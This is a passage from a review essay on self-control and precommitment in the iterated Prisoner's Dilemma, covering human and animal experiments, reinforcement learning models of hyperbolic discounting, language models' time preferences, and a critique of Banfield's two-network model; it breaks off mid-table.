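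Brown and Lovett's own experiments suggest that many players had not worked the game out. Fifty students at Carnegie Mellon University played a computer version in which they could see the contents of all the boxes. They cooperated on 81.6 per cent of the first 40 turns and 86.5 per cent of all 100. Their average score on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance test, was over 700 out of 800, and they said afterwards that they had treated the game as a mathematical problem. Another 30 students, who could not see the keys in the boxes or a reminder of their last move, still cooperated on 81 per cent of turns.

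Cooperation fell sharply when the rewards became uncertain. Brown and Lovett gave each box a fixed chance of paying 5 points, chosen so that for one group the average payoffs were still 3, 4, 1 and 2. Students in this group cooperated on 53.5 per cent of turns, not significantly different from random choice, and showed no sign of learning over 100 turns. They may have been no more impulsive than the other students, but they found it much harder to learn what their choices led to. A neural network that learns the game only from its payoffs has the same difficulty, so a low cooperation rate could be due to poor learning rather than impatience.

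An intermediate cooperation rate can also be misleading. Of the 80 students in the versions with certain rewards, 61 settled on cooperating every time. Another 11 repeated a cycle of opening the red left box, the red right box and the green left box, so their cooperation rate of 67 per cent came from a fixed routine rather than from resisting temptation two times out of three. They averaged 2.67 points per turn, compared with 3 for constant cooperation. The remaining eight alternated between defecting and cooperating, and averaged 2.5.

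### Reciprocation

Forest Baker and Rachlin (2001) varied how reliably the other player reciprocated. In their experiment, which Banfield also describes, a computer replaced the second player and the boxes had the same payoffs. The researchers told players the probability p that the computer would copy their last move. Otherwise it made the opposite move. Over the last 15 of 100 trials, people cooperated more when p was higher.

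The payoffs alone could explain this. A player who cooperates gives up 1 point now and changes the chance that the computer will cooperate next time from 1 − p to p. The computer's cooperation is worth 2 points to the player, so the expected gain is 2(2p − 1), which is more than the point given up only if p is above 3/4. At p = 1/2, the player's move has no effect on what the computer does. A selfish player who could calculate this gain would therefore defect at low values of p and cooperate at high ones, without any sense of cooperating with a future self.

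Banfield further concluded that if precommitment makes a person more likely to cooperate with themselves later, it should increase cooperation now. This became the premise of Banfield's neural model. Baker and Rachlin's experiment supports only part of the argument, because it changed what players could expect from the computer but gave them no way to precommit.

Rats can also learn to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates. In *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, a rat chose between two arms of a maze, while the experimenters placed a second rat in one of two compartments according to the Tit-for-Tat rule. The first rat received food for mutual cooperation or for exploiting its partner, and a pinch on the tail for mutual defection or for being exploited. The rats did not cooperate significantly in the first session, but they cooperated 63 per cent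 of the time in the second and 58 per cent once their behaviour had settled. The researchers noted that people playing against Tit-for-Tat had cooperated at very similar rates. However, the rats learned without instructions, so they may have reached these rates through a different kind of reasoning.

### Committing to five moves

In *Commitment and Self-Control in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Locey and Rachlin (2012) had participants play against a computer that used Tit-for-Tat and earn points that they could exchange for gift cards. Instead of choosing each move freely, some participants could give up a few points to commit to cooperating for their next five moves. Others could commit to defecting on the same terms, and a control group could not commit.

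Most participants who could commit to cooperating used that option repeatedly, as did most who could commit to defecting. After long experience, the first group cooperated more than the control group, and the second cooperated less. When Locey and Rachlin offered both commitments at once, participants strongly preferred the one that forced cooperation.

It is odd that people paid to commit themselves to defection, since they could defect without committing, and five defections in a row are a poor strategy against Tit-for-Tat. Perhaps some participants preferred to make one decision instead of five, or misjudged what defection would earn. Whatever the reason, this shows that paying for a restriction is not enough to demonstrate self-control. Participants' preference for committing to cooperation when they could commit to either choice is better evidence. They also had no strategic reason to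 commit, because the computer responded only to their moves.

Commitment might also have helped by making people compare runs of moves instead of single moves. Danielson's simple learner came to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat this way. If Locey and Rachlin's participants had learned to cooperate in the same way, they should have kept cooperating without the commitment.

In a second experiment, Locey and Rachlin removed the commitment option at the end of the session, and participants lost their gains relative to the control group. The option seems to have increased cooperation only while people could use it. If the count included forced moves, some of that increase was automatic, because a player who has committed to cooperate can't defect for five trials. Experimenters could test artificial agents in the same way, by letting an agent use a commitment for some time, then removing it and checking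 whether the agent still cooperates.

### The chance of another round

Economists have mostly studied repetition without commitment, by changing the chance that the same two people will play another round. Early results were mixed. In one experiment by Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, cooperation in the first round rose from 19 to 30 to 36 per cent as the chance of another round rose from about 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. In another, it rose from 18 to 37 per cent and then fell to 29. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, pointed out that the participants had played against the experimenter and were not paid in proportion to their points.

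In Dal Bó's own experiment, people played one another through computers and met each partner in only one game. They earned a dollar for every 200 points. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round determined whether the game continued. In the other half, the players knew the number of rounds in advance, and Dal Bó matched this number to the average length of the games with a die. For example, a game with a continuation probability of 3/4 lasts four rounds on average, so Dal Bó compared it with a game of exactly four rounds.

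People cooperated 9 per cent of the time in single-round games and 38 per cent when each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another. The length of the game could not fully explain the difference, because people cooperated more in the first round if the game might continue indefinitely than if it had a fixed end, even when the average number of rounds was the same. In the last round of a fixed-length game, they cooperated about as much as in a single-round game. The theory predicts this pattern if people cooperate because of what their partner may do later.

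Dal Bó also tested whether small changes in the payoffs mattered at a continuation probability of 1/2. The table gives each game's threshold for sustaining cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P):

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T, R, P, S | 100, 65, 35, 10 | 100, 75, 45, 10 |
| Threshold | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Rounds in which both cooperated | under 3% | almost 19% |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only in Game 2, and people achieved it far more often there, though still in fewer than one fifth of rounds. One likely reason is that players doubted their partners would cooperate, which can make even a patient player defect. If a partner in Game 2 either cooperates until the first defection or always defects, opening with cooperation at a continuation probability of 1/2 is worthwhile only when the chance of a cooperative partner is at least 87.5 per cent. At a continuation probability of 3/4,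 a 35 per cent chance is enough.

Cooperation also depends on keeping the same partner. Dal Bó cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which people cooperated 55 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and a continuation probability of 0.9. When partners changed after every round, the rate was 6 per cent. Those players still had many rounds ahead of them, but they could not expect the person they had just helped to return the favour.

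Experience can increase or reduce cooperation. In Dal Bó's games with a fixed end, people at first cooperated more than 20 per cent of the time, but learned to defect as they played more games. In some of the games with an uncertain end, they learned to cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, likewise found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. A single average over a whole experiment can hide these trends and trends within each game. In the ten-round games that Dal Bó reviews, for instance, people cooperated often at first and less towards the end.

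*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2018) pooled data from experiments on games with an uncertain end. Repetition affected cooperation, and people were more likely to cooperate when cooperation could be an equilibrium. An artificial agent that cooperates at the same rate regardless of the payoffs and the chance of another round therefore does not behave as people do, even if its average rate matches theirs.

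### Patience and a known partner

Telling people exactly what their partner will do removes most of the doubt about it. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against robots that they knew would cooperate until the first defection and then defect for ever. The best reply is either to cooperate throughout or to defect throughout, depending on the continuation probability. People cooperated more in the first round when the continuation probability was higher, but they also cooperated more than the theory predicted.

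Some players then made choices that are hard to explain by patience or trust. Some cooperated for a while and then defected, perhaps because they thought the game was about to end. Others defected first and cooperated afterwards, although the robot would never cooperate with them again and each cooperative move could only lose them points. People who scored higher on a measure of cognitive ability made this mistake less often. The cooperation rate therefore partly measures how well a player carries out a plan, even when the partner is known.

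Patience is harder to isolate. Dal Bó paid participants at the end of the session, so defecting in the first round did not get them money any sooner than waiting for later rounds. The continuation probability changed how likely future points were, while the delay before people could spend them stayed much the same. In the theory, probability and delay have the same effect on the value of later rounds, but a person could be very sensitive to one and not to the other. The pigeons' grain and the pictures in *Restricting Temptations* are closer to a smaller-sooner reward, because the animals and people could enjoy them immediately.

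Brown and Lovett ran a more direct test in their one-player game by lengthening the wait between rounds and leaving everything else unchanged. Students cooperated on 86.4 per cent of turns when they waited three seconds between choices and 86.1 per cent when they waited nine. The waits were short and the rewards were only points, so the students may have had little reason to be impatient. But the result suggests that people can play a game designed to measure self-control without being much tempted by the earlier reward.

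## Which learning agents can precommit against themselves

Pigeons that give up access to a small, early reward may have learned to do so from the rewards alone. An artificial learner's ability to do the same depends on how it discounts delayed rewards, which can be tested with a single learner and no partner. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010), in *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, turned the pigeons' problem into a small decision task and ran four kinds of learner on it.

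### A choice about a later choice

The agent starts in state P and moves to either C or N. In C, after a delay, it chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. In N, after the same delay, it can only wait for the larger reward. In the main simulation, the small reward was 10 units one step after the choice, the large reward was 50 units after 50 steps, and P came 100 steps before the choice.

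Kurth-Nelson and Redish count a choice as precommitment only if the agent prefers N to C at the start but would prefer the small reward once in C. If the agent would have waited for the large reward in C anyway, moving to N doesn't prevent it from choosing the small one, because it wouldn't have done so.

All four models use temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of each state towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. Since two paths lead out of C, its value settles at an average of the two rewards' discounted values, weighted by how often the agent takes each path. An agent that usually takes the small reward therefore learns a value for C that is closer to the small reward's discounted value, although it never predicts its own behaviour.

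### Why one discount factor gives no reason to bind

Let S and L be the values of the small and large rewards to an agent that has to choose between them, and let p be the probability that it takes the small one. At that point C is worth pS + (1 − p)L, and N is worth L. If the agent discounts exponentially and P comes D steps earlier, it multiplies both values by γ^D. Seen from P, the value of C minus the value of N is

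γ^D · p · (S − L).

The delay D changes the size of this difference but not its sign. If the agent prefers the small reward, it also prefers C however far ahead it decides, so it has no reason to bind itself.

Even if the agent prefers the large reward, N is worth slightly more than C whenever p is above zero. Learning agents often take the worse option because they have to try actions to learn what reward each one brings. Such an agent might choose N, and even give up some reward to do so, to avoid its own mistakes. An experimenter who counted only choices of N could take this for self-control. Changing D would help tell the two apart, since an exponential discounter values C and N in the same ratio at every D.

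### Hyperbolic learners that still fail

Giving the learner a hyperbolic discounting formula does not solve the problem, because temporal-difference learning looks only one state ahead and so applies the formula afresh at each state. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, compared a wait of ten steps in a single state with a chain of ten states lasting one step each. With k = 1, the single wait leaves 1/11 of a reward's value. The chain halves the value ten times, leaving less than 1/1,000, so the learner discounts exponentially over the chain, with γ = 0.5.

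Three of the four models in the 2010 comparison could not precommit:

- The semi-Markov model treats a long wait as one state and applies the hyperbolic formula to the whole of it.
- The average reward model subtracts a fixed amount of value at each step, and sets that amount according to the average reward per step.
- The hyperbolically discounted temporal-difference model, or HDTD, adjusts its discounting to the average reward per trial.

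The average reward and HDTD models discount hyperbolically along a single path to a reward, but not where the path branches. All three models, including the semi-Markov model, store one value for each state, and the delay before the choice never changes which option has the higher value. In the semi-Markov model, for example, C is worth about 4.3 and N about 1.0 when the choice arrives. The 100-step delay divides both values by 101, so the agent still prefers C.

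### Many learners in parallel

The model that did precommit, μAgents, consists of many temporal-difference learners working in parallel, each with its own discount factor and value estimates. The overall agent averages these estimates and chooses each option in proportion to its average value.

Two learners are enough to show how this can reverse a preference. Suppose they have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, and the choice is between 50 now and 100 three steps later:

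| | 50, at the time | 100, at the time | 50, ten steps ahead | 100, ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner with γ = 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Learner with γ = 0.9 | 50 | 72.9 | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| Average | 50 | 42.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

The impatient learner always prefers the 50 and the patient one always prefers the 100. At the time of the choice, the impatient learner's preference is strong enough to determine the average. Ten steps earlier, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the impatient learner, so the patient learner's preference determines the average. The pair would therefore choose N in advance but take the 50 if they reached C, although neither learner's preference changes.

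With many learners whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is a hyperbola. A learner with discount factor γ multiplies a reward d steps away by γ^d. The average of γ^d over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is

∫₀¹ γ^d dγ = [γ^(d+1)/(d + 1)]₀¹ = 1/(1 + d).

This is the hyperbolic discount function with k = 1. An uneven spread of discount factors gives other values of k.

This works only if the learners keep separate estimates of value. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish made them share one estimate in the 2009 simulations, discounting over a chain of states became exponential again. The effect of a further delay depends on whether a state's value comes mainly from impatient or from patient learners, and a single shared estimate does not preserve that information.

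In the main precommitment simulation, 1,000 learners together preferred the small reward in C by 5.2 to 1, yet preferred N to C by 2.3 to 1. The hyperbolic formula gives similar ratios. In C, the small reward is worth 10/2 = 5 and the large one 50/51, or about 0.98. From P, they are worth 0.10 and 0.33. Because the agent would sometimes wait for the large reward in C, C is worth about 0.14 from P, compared with 0.33 for N.

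### Who precommits most

The model reproduces Rachlin and Green's finding that pigeons precommit more often when the choice is further in the future. It also makes less obvious predictions, for example that if two pairs of rewards are equally tempting at the time of the choice, the agent will precommit more readily for the pair in which the large reward is much larger and comes much later.

The effect of impulsiveness depends on how far ahead the agent can bind itself. The following table applies the hyperbolic formula to the same rewards of 10 and 50. It gives the value of N divided by the value of C, so a figure above 1 means that the agent prefers to bind itself:

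| | 5 steps before the choice | 100 steps before the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Slower discounting (k = 0.1) | 1.11 | 1.59 |
| Faster discounting (k = 1) | 0.67 | 2.43 |

The fast discounter will not precommit five steps ahead, because the small reward is already too close. At 100 steps, it prefers precommitment more strongly than the slow discounter does. Its discount curve flattens out sooner, so two distant rewards seem almost equally far away and the larger one looks better. The most impulsive agents can therefore have the strongest preference for precommitment. *Restricting Temptations* reports a consistent correlation between impulsiveness and gains from precommitment, though that correlation may be inflated.

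Precommitment also depends on the height of the discount curve at long delays. With 100 learners instead of 1,000, the average curve looked almost the same, but under the chosen settings the agent no longer precommitted. Kurth-Nelson and Redish then raised the discount factor of the most patient of the 100 learners from 0.99 to 0.999, and precommitment returned. After 150 steps, a reward keeps 22 per cent of its value for a learner with γ = 0.99 and 86 per cent for one with γ = 0.999. It is worth very little to most of the other learners, so a single very patient learner can determine whether the agent precommits.

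The same sensitivity could matter for people. In their 2012 review, Kurth-Nelson and Redish took the measured discount curves of two people with nearly the same best-fitting k. They predicted how each would choose between $100 immediately and $150 a day later, with a chance to bind themselves six days ahead. The model predicted that one would prefer the $100 only modestly but refuse to precommit, while the other would prefer it strongly and precommit. An experimenter who knows only an agent's approximate discount rate may therefore not be able to predict whether it will bind itself.

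### A rival model and deep networks

Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, challenged the claim that only parallel learners can precommit, reporting that HDTD can too after a minor change. The original model scales its discounting by the total reward available in a trial. In unpublished simulations, they scaled it by the reward still to come instead and saw precommitment. The change probably works because C usually leads to 10 units and N always leads to 50, so values now fall at different rates on the two paths and a delay can reverse their order.

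This weakens the case for parallel learners as the only mechanism, but not the argument about exponential discounting. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had acknowledged that a system with one value per state might precommit if it had extra information, such as the time left until each reward, or could look ahead. Zarr and colleagues also asked 25 people to value hypothetical series of three $1,000 payments. HDTD predicts that payments close together raise one another's value, while the parallel model values each separately. The parallel model generally fitted the answers better. This is evidence about how people discount, not about which artificial learners can precommit.

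Fedus, Gelada and colleagues brought the parallel method to deep reinforcement learning, which trains networks with many layers, in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). Their network processes the situation once, then estimates each action's value under each of many discount factors. A weighted sum of these estimates approximates hyperbolic values.

The first test used a simple world where the agent picks one of several paths. Longer paths end in larger rewards, but at every step the agent risks dying, and it does not know how high the risk is. When the agent's assumptions about the risk were correct, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best learner with a single discount factor. But the agent makes only one decision in this world, so it has no earlier opportunity to bind itself.

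The network also outperformed Rainbow, a strong existing agent, on 14 of 19 Atari video games. Fedus and colleagues then built a version that learned values for many discount factors but used only one of them to choose its actions, and it did nearly as well. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly or entirely from learning over many horizons, rather than from acting on hyperbolic values. A network that learns with many discount factors but always acts on the same one has no conflict between its present and later preferences. Research on such networks continues, for example in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

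Fedus and colleagues, following Peter Sozou, justify hyperbolic discounting by uncertainty about risk. An agent that faces a known, constant risk of losing a reward should discount exponentially. If the risk is constant but unknown, the agent has to average over many exponential curves, and with suitable beliefs about the risk, the average is the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt) for a reward t steps away.

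But this kind of uncertainty need not give the agent a reason to bind itself. The hyperbolic discounter above, with k = 1, prefers 100 units in thirteen days to 50 in ten. If it survives the ten days, it has evidence that the risk is low. Given that evidence, it values the 100, now three days away, at about 79, so it still prefers waiting to taking the 50 immediately. Its preference reverses only if it ignores this evidence.

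### Language models and delayed money

Researchers usually test language models' patience by asking them, as psychologists ask people, whether they would take some money now or more later. Early models seemed less patient than people. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found this in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 prioritized getting a reward early over getting a larger one. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reported that every model tested discounted future rewards more steeply than people do.

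More recent results mostly show the opposite. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models had discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a small Qwen3 model more biased towards the present but a larger one more patient.

A model with a low discount rate may still have a reason to precommit. *Artificial Finance* (2025) separates the discount factor δ, which applies to each period of delay, from a factor β, which applies once to any reward that is not immediate. If β is below 1, immediate rewards get extra weight and preferences can reverse. On both measures, seven language models ranked near the patient end of a list of 53 countries. Four models had δ above 1, which is hard to interpret as a preference because it would mean that they valued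 a reward more the longer they had to wait for it. Gemini's median β was 1.13, so it gave extra weight to delayed rewards and would have no need to guard against immediate temptation.

The evidence on the shape of the discount curve conflicts. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various amounts after 1 to 60 months, and estimated the amount at each delay that they valued the same as $1,000 now. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and larger models' answers fitted a hyperbola better and an exponential curve worse. But in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models, including several that reason before answering, did not respond to delays and larger payments in the orderly way either curve requires.

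*EconEvals* (2025) found more consistency. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, repeating each question 20 times and reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions. It then fitted an interest rate to each model's choices. All but one of the models were fairly consistent, and newer ones tended to be more so. The models also followed an interest rate well when the prompt specified one. A constant interest rate means exponential discounting, so a sentence in the prompt can turn such a model into an agent with no reason to precommit.

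In all three tests, the smaller reward is available immediately. A hyperbolic curve implies that preferences would reverse if both rewards moved further away, but none of the tests includes that case. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a more direct method that offers a model the same pair of rewards twice, once with the smaller one immediate and once with both far in the future.

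Even if a model's choice reverses, the reversal may not reflect the model's own preferences. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model explained its choice of when to switch from the earlier to the later reward by saying that it had "simulated a plausible human-like decision pattern". Models' explanations of their own answers are weak evidence, but a model trained on text about human discounting could produce a hyperbolic curve by imitation, without being tempted by anything.

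Some models also have trouble using information about time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the small model Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave it a deadline one to five years away. Only the six-month payment could meet the deadline, but the model chose the ten-year payment about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. A model that fails this test might accept or refuse a binding offer for reasons unrelated to temptation.

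Researchers can also change a model's apparent patience by altering its internal activity. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern to Qwen3-4B's activity, the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies a similar method to advice about taking money now or later, using a pattern learned from other kinds of question. With such methods, an experimenter could make a model impatient only at the moment of choice and test whether it binds itself beforehand.

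### Where the conflict comes from

A standard reinforcement learner has one discount factor, which its designer sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this with economics, where the discount factor describes an agent's preferences. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor also keeps the sum of endless future rewards finite and helps value estimates converge, so designers often treat it as a setting to tune. When an agent with γ = 0.99 waits for a large reward, it is following its discount factor and has no contrary preference to overcome.

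The same is true in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. A learner with a single discount factor may or may not be patient enough to cooperate with Tit-for-Tat, but its preference will not reverse as the rewards get closer. If it accepts a restriction on its future moves, it does so for some reason other than self-control.

A test of self-control in learning agents has to specify where the agent's internal conflict comes from. In the μAgents model, it comes from learners with different discount factors, whose value estimates are averaged to choose an action. In their 2012 review, Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that it could also come from separate decision systems, for example if a planning system looks far ahead but a habitual system takes over when the reward is near. They expect a habitual agent to bind itself only after experiencing the consequences repeatedly, whereas a planner could do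 so in a new situation. Banfield's model instead places the conflict between its two networks.

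## Two networks as a divided self

An inner conflict is easy to observe when each side has its own network, because each side then makes its own moves. Banfield built such a model at Birkbeck in the early 2000s. According to Birkbeck's project page, *Modelling of Self-Control*, one aim was to find out whether people are born with the ability to precommit or learn it as they grow up.

Economists were already familiar with the idea of a divided mind. Shefrin and Thaler (1978) argued in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* that self-control is paradoxical unless the mind contains more than one partly independent system. They treated a person as an organisation, with conflicts like those that arise when one party acts on behalf of another.

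Banfield's two systems are a higher brain, which represents the frontal lobes and plans, and a lower brain, which represents the limbic system and acts on instinct. In what Banfield calls the Control Model, the higher brain overrides the lower one. Banfield instead proposed a Cooperating Model, in which the two are separate players that have to learn to work together. They count as cooperating only if they choose the larger, later reward, so if both sides of a student want to go to the pub, both count as defecting even though they agree.

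### A far-sighted network and a myopic one

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, each of Banfield's networks has two inputs, two hidden layers of six units and two outputs. The first input is on if the opposing network cooperated in the previous round, and the second is on if it defected. The outputs stand for cooperating and defecting. A network receives no information about its own last move or about earlier rounds.

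Such a network has 74 adjustable weights, but once they settle it can follow only four rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other network's last move, or do the opposite of that move. Copying is the same as Tit-for-Tat after the first round, so the networks can reciprocate. The percentages Banfield reports for each outcome aren't enough to tell which of these rules they learned.

Networks usually learn by comparing their output with a correct answer, but here there is only a payoff. The network that represents the lower brain deals with this by using the selective bootstrap rule, which Widrow, Gupta and Maitra devised in 1973. After a success, the rule treats whatever the network did as the correct answer. After a failure, it treats the opposite as correct. The change in a weight is

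- after a success: Δw = η(a − s)x
- after a failure: Δw = η(1 − a − s)x

where a is the unit's output, s is the weighted sum of its inputs, x is the input on that connection and η is the learning rate. Suppose that s is 0.8, the output is 1, x is 1 and η is 0.1. A success raises the weight by 0.02, which brings the sum closer to 1. A failure lowers it by 0.08, which brings the sum closer to 0. The rule takes no account of later rewards, so Banfield considers this network myopic.

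The network that represents the higher brain learns by temporal differences. Its error and the resulting change in a weight are

- δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)
- Δw = αδx

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, V is the estimated value of a situation and α is the step size. The term γV(next) gives the network some concern for the future, so Banfield considers it far-sighted.

The network that values future rewards gives them little weight. Banfield set its discount factor, γ, to 0.1 for the iterated game, so a reward one round away counts for a tenth of an immediate one, and a reward two rounds away for a hundredth. The other network gives future rewards no weight. With Banfield's payoffs, cooperating with Tit-for-Tat is worthwhile only if a player's discount factor is at least 0.5, so in theory both networks should defect.

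The far-sighted network also looks up V in a table, which the myopic network lacks. The table has an entry for each combination of the other network's last move and the far-sighted network's reply. Banfield set the starting values by hand, giving 1 to defecting against a cooperator, 0.5 to mutual cooperation and 0 to the other two combinations. During play, the program moves each entry a little towards the next one that comes up, using a formula that contains no payoff. The payoffs affect the weights directly, but the table only ever mixes Banfield's starting values. A difference in behaviour between the two networks could therefore come from the table rather than from patience.

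### Dividing a shrinking pot

Banfield first tried the networks on a version of Rubinstein's bargaining game in which the pot shrinks each turn. Like the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, this game involves impatience and partly conflicting interests, but it is simpler, so it was suitable for developing the model.

Each network first played an opponent that replied at random. Banfield used these games to choose the number of units and the learning settings, including the low discount factor. When the players knew the size of the pot, a discount factor of 0.5 consistently led to fewer mistakes than 0.1. Banfield rejected 0.5 because its results fluctuated more and it seemed "too middling".

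The two networks did about equally well against the random opponent. When they were given the size of the pot, the far-sighted one did slightly better and won 51 per cent. The myopic network usually accepted the first offer it received.

The difference was much larger when the networks played each other:

| | Far-sighted network's share | Myopic network's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the size of the pot | 89% | 11% |
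| Both know the size of the pot | 86% | 14% |

Banfield took this as confirmation that the more patient player gets more, as bargaining theory predicts, but the theory predicts a smaller advantage here. With discount factors of 0.1 and 0, Rubinstein's formula gives the more patient player the whole pot when it proposes first and 10 per cent when it proposes second. Banfield chose at random who proposed first, so the average should be 55 per cent. The shrinking pot makes both players less patient and brings this average slightly closer to half.

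The starting values in the far-sighted network's table are a more likely explanation. For this game, Banfield set them to 1 for accepting at least half of the pot, 0 for accepting nothing when nothing was left, and 0.5 for everything else. The network therefore started with some information about which deals were good. The myopic network had to learn this by trial and error, and it often accepted poor offers. Its losses are evidence that it learned the game badly, but they provide little evidence about the effect of patience.

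Banfield then turned to the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma because Brown and Rachlin had linked that game to self-control and their results were available for comparison.

### Individual and shared rewards

In the first experiment with the iterated game, each network received its own payoff from the matrix with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. In the second, both networks received the sum of those payoffs. Games lasted 1,000 rounds, and the networks did most of their learning in the first 150. The table gives the percentage of rounds that ended in each outcome in Banfield's three trials of each version:

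| | Individual rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 12, 3, 2 | 28, 50, 55 |
| CD | 44, 57, 39 | 45, 1, 32 |
| DC | 11, 26, 37 | 0, 39, 12 |
| DD | 33, 14, 22 | 27, 9, 1 |

With individual rewards, one network exploited the other in most rounds. The two rarely cooperated with each other and did not settle on mutual defection.

The thesis does not make clear which network exploited the other more, because Banfield's captions are inconsistent about whether the first letter refers to the far-sighted network or the myopic one. The payoffs help to settle this for the version with individual rewards. When only one network defects, it earns 3 points more than the other, and in all other rounds they earn the same, so whichever network earns more over a game must have defected more often. Banfield reports that the far-sighted network consistently earned more. If so, it defected in 77, 71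 and 61 per cent of rounds in the three trials, while the myopic network defected in 44, 40 and 59 per cent.

This contradicts the thesis's conclusion that the far-sighted network mostly cooperated, the myopic one mostly defected, and both behaved like the brain systems they represented. Banfield's summary of the bargaining games also says the pot was split close to half, which is true of the games against the random opponent but not of those between the two networks.

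Mutual cooperation was more common when the networks shared the reward. Their combined payoff also rose, from 0.79–0.89 points a round to 1.01–1.54. Two networks choosing at random would both cooperate in 25 per cent of rounds and earn a combined 1 point a round, so the first of the three trials with a shared reward was hardly better than chance.

Banfield interprets the increase as learning to cooperate with oneself. But the shared reward changes the game:

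| | Myopic network cooperates | Myopic network defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Far-sighted network cooperates** | 2 | 1 |
| **Far-sighted network defects** | 1 | 0 |

Cooperating adds 1 to the payoff both networks receive, whatever the other network does. Cooperation therefore dominates, and the gain comes in the same round. Even a learner that gives no weight to future payoffs should cooperate here, so if it doesn't, it hasn't learned the game.

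Banfield acknowledges that this matrix is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, but defends it as similar to the one Brown and Rachlin used. Their game also had a single total to maximise when one person played alone. But in their game, defecting brought a larger reward on the current turn and left the player worse off on the next, which made it a test of self-control. In Banfield's matrix, where the reward is shared, defecting brings a smaller immediate reward and no later advantage.

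Between the two versions, Banfield changed both the reward and the far-sighted network's table. In the table, Banfield raised the starting value of mutual cooperation from 0.5 to 1 and lowered that of exploiting a cooperator from 1 to 0.5. Some of the increase in cooperation could therefore come from the change in starting values.

It is also difficult to find the smaller-sooner reward in the model. In Banfield's example of the student, the outcomes are as follows:

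| Outcome | What the student does |
|---|---|
| CC | Stays at home and studies well |
| CD | Stays at home but studies less well, wishing to be at the pub |
| DC | Goes to the pub but feels guilty |
| DD | Goes to the pub and enjoys it |

Enjoying the pub pays 0, less than studying pays in the same round, although it should be the tempting option. Banfield also identifies the smaller-sooner reward with the temptation payoff of 2. A network earns this by defecting alone, but the other network then loses 1, so the student as a whole gets less than from mutual cooperation. The temptation therefore exists only for each network in the version with individual rewards, not for the student as a whole.

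### Three ways to model precommitment

Banfield then added what the thesis calls a bias towards future rewards, which was meant to act like precommitment. Banfield tried three ways of building it in, each with a value between 0 and 1 that stayed fixed during a trial.

The first used the network's bias node, an extra unit whose constant signal shifts how readily other units switch on. This signal is normally 1, but Banfield set it to values between 0.1 and 0.9 and gave each network its individual reward. As the value rose, the networks' combined payoff increased and the gap between their payoffs narrowed, which Banfield attributes to more mutual cooperation.

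As Banfield points out, however, a network can cancel the change by adjusting its weights. A signal of 0.1 with a weight of 10 has the same effect as a signal of 0.5 with a weight of 2. Nothing about the node refers to the future, either, and it may only have changed the speed of learning. Under the far-sighted network's rule, both the change in a weight and the weight's effect on the next unit are proportional to the signal. For the same error, a signal of 0.9 therefore changes the node's influence 81 times as fast as a signal of 0.1.

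The second method kept the ordinary bias node and added a third input with a constant value. This time, the networks shared the reward. Banfield gave the extra input to both networks or to only one, with the following percentages of mutual cooperation:

| Value of the extra input | Both networks | Far-sighted network only | Myopic network only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 24 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 55 | 32 |
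| 0.9 | 69 | 35 | 89 |

The 89 per cent rate of mutual cooperation is the highest in any of these experiments. It would also have a plausible explanation, since the myopic system is the one that most needs restraining. Banfield concludes that the bias and cooperation are directly related for this network.

The rest of the table gives little support to that conclusion. An input of 0.01 can have hardly any effect, yet mutual cooperation ranged from 24 to 60 per cent at that value, compared with 28 to 55 per cent without any extra input. The networks start with random weights, and Banfield ran only three games for each setting, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The 89 per cent is harder to attribute to chance, but it is one result out of nine, and mutual cooperation had barely changed between 0.01 and 0.5.

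Banfield holds that the extra input avoids the cancellation problem. But a constant input has the same effect as the network's existing bias node, whose weights can still change to offset the extra input. The extra input also carries no information about the game or later rewards.

The third method changed the payoffs. Banfield added a number ψ (psi) to the shared reward when only the far-sighted network cooperated and subtracted it when only the myopic network did:

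| | Myopic network cooperates | Myopic network defects |
|---|---|---|
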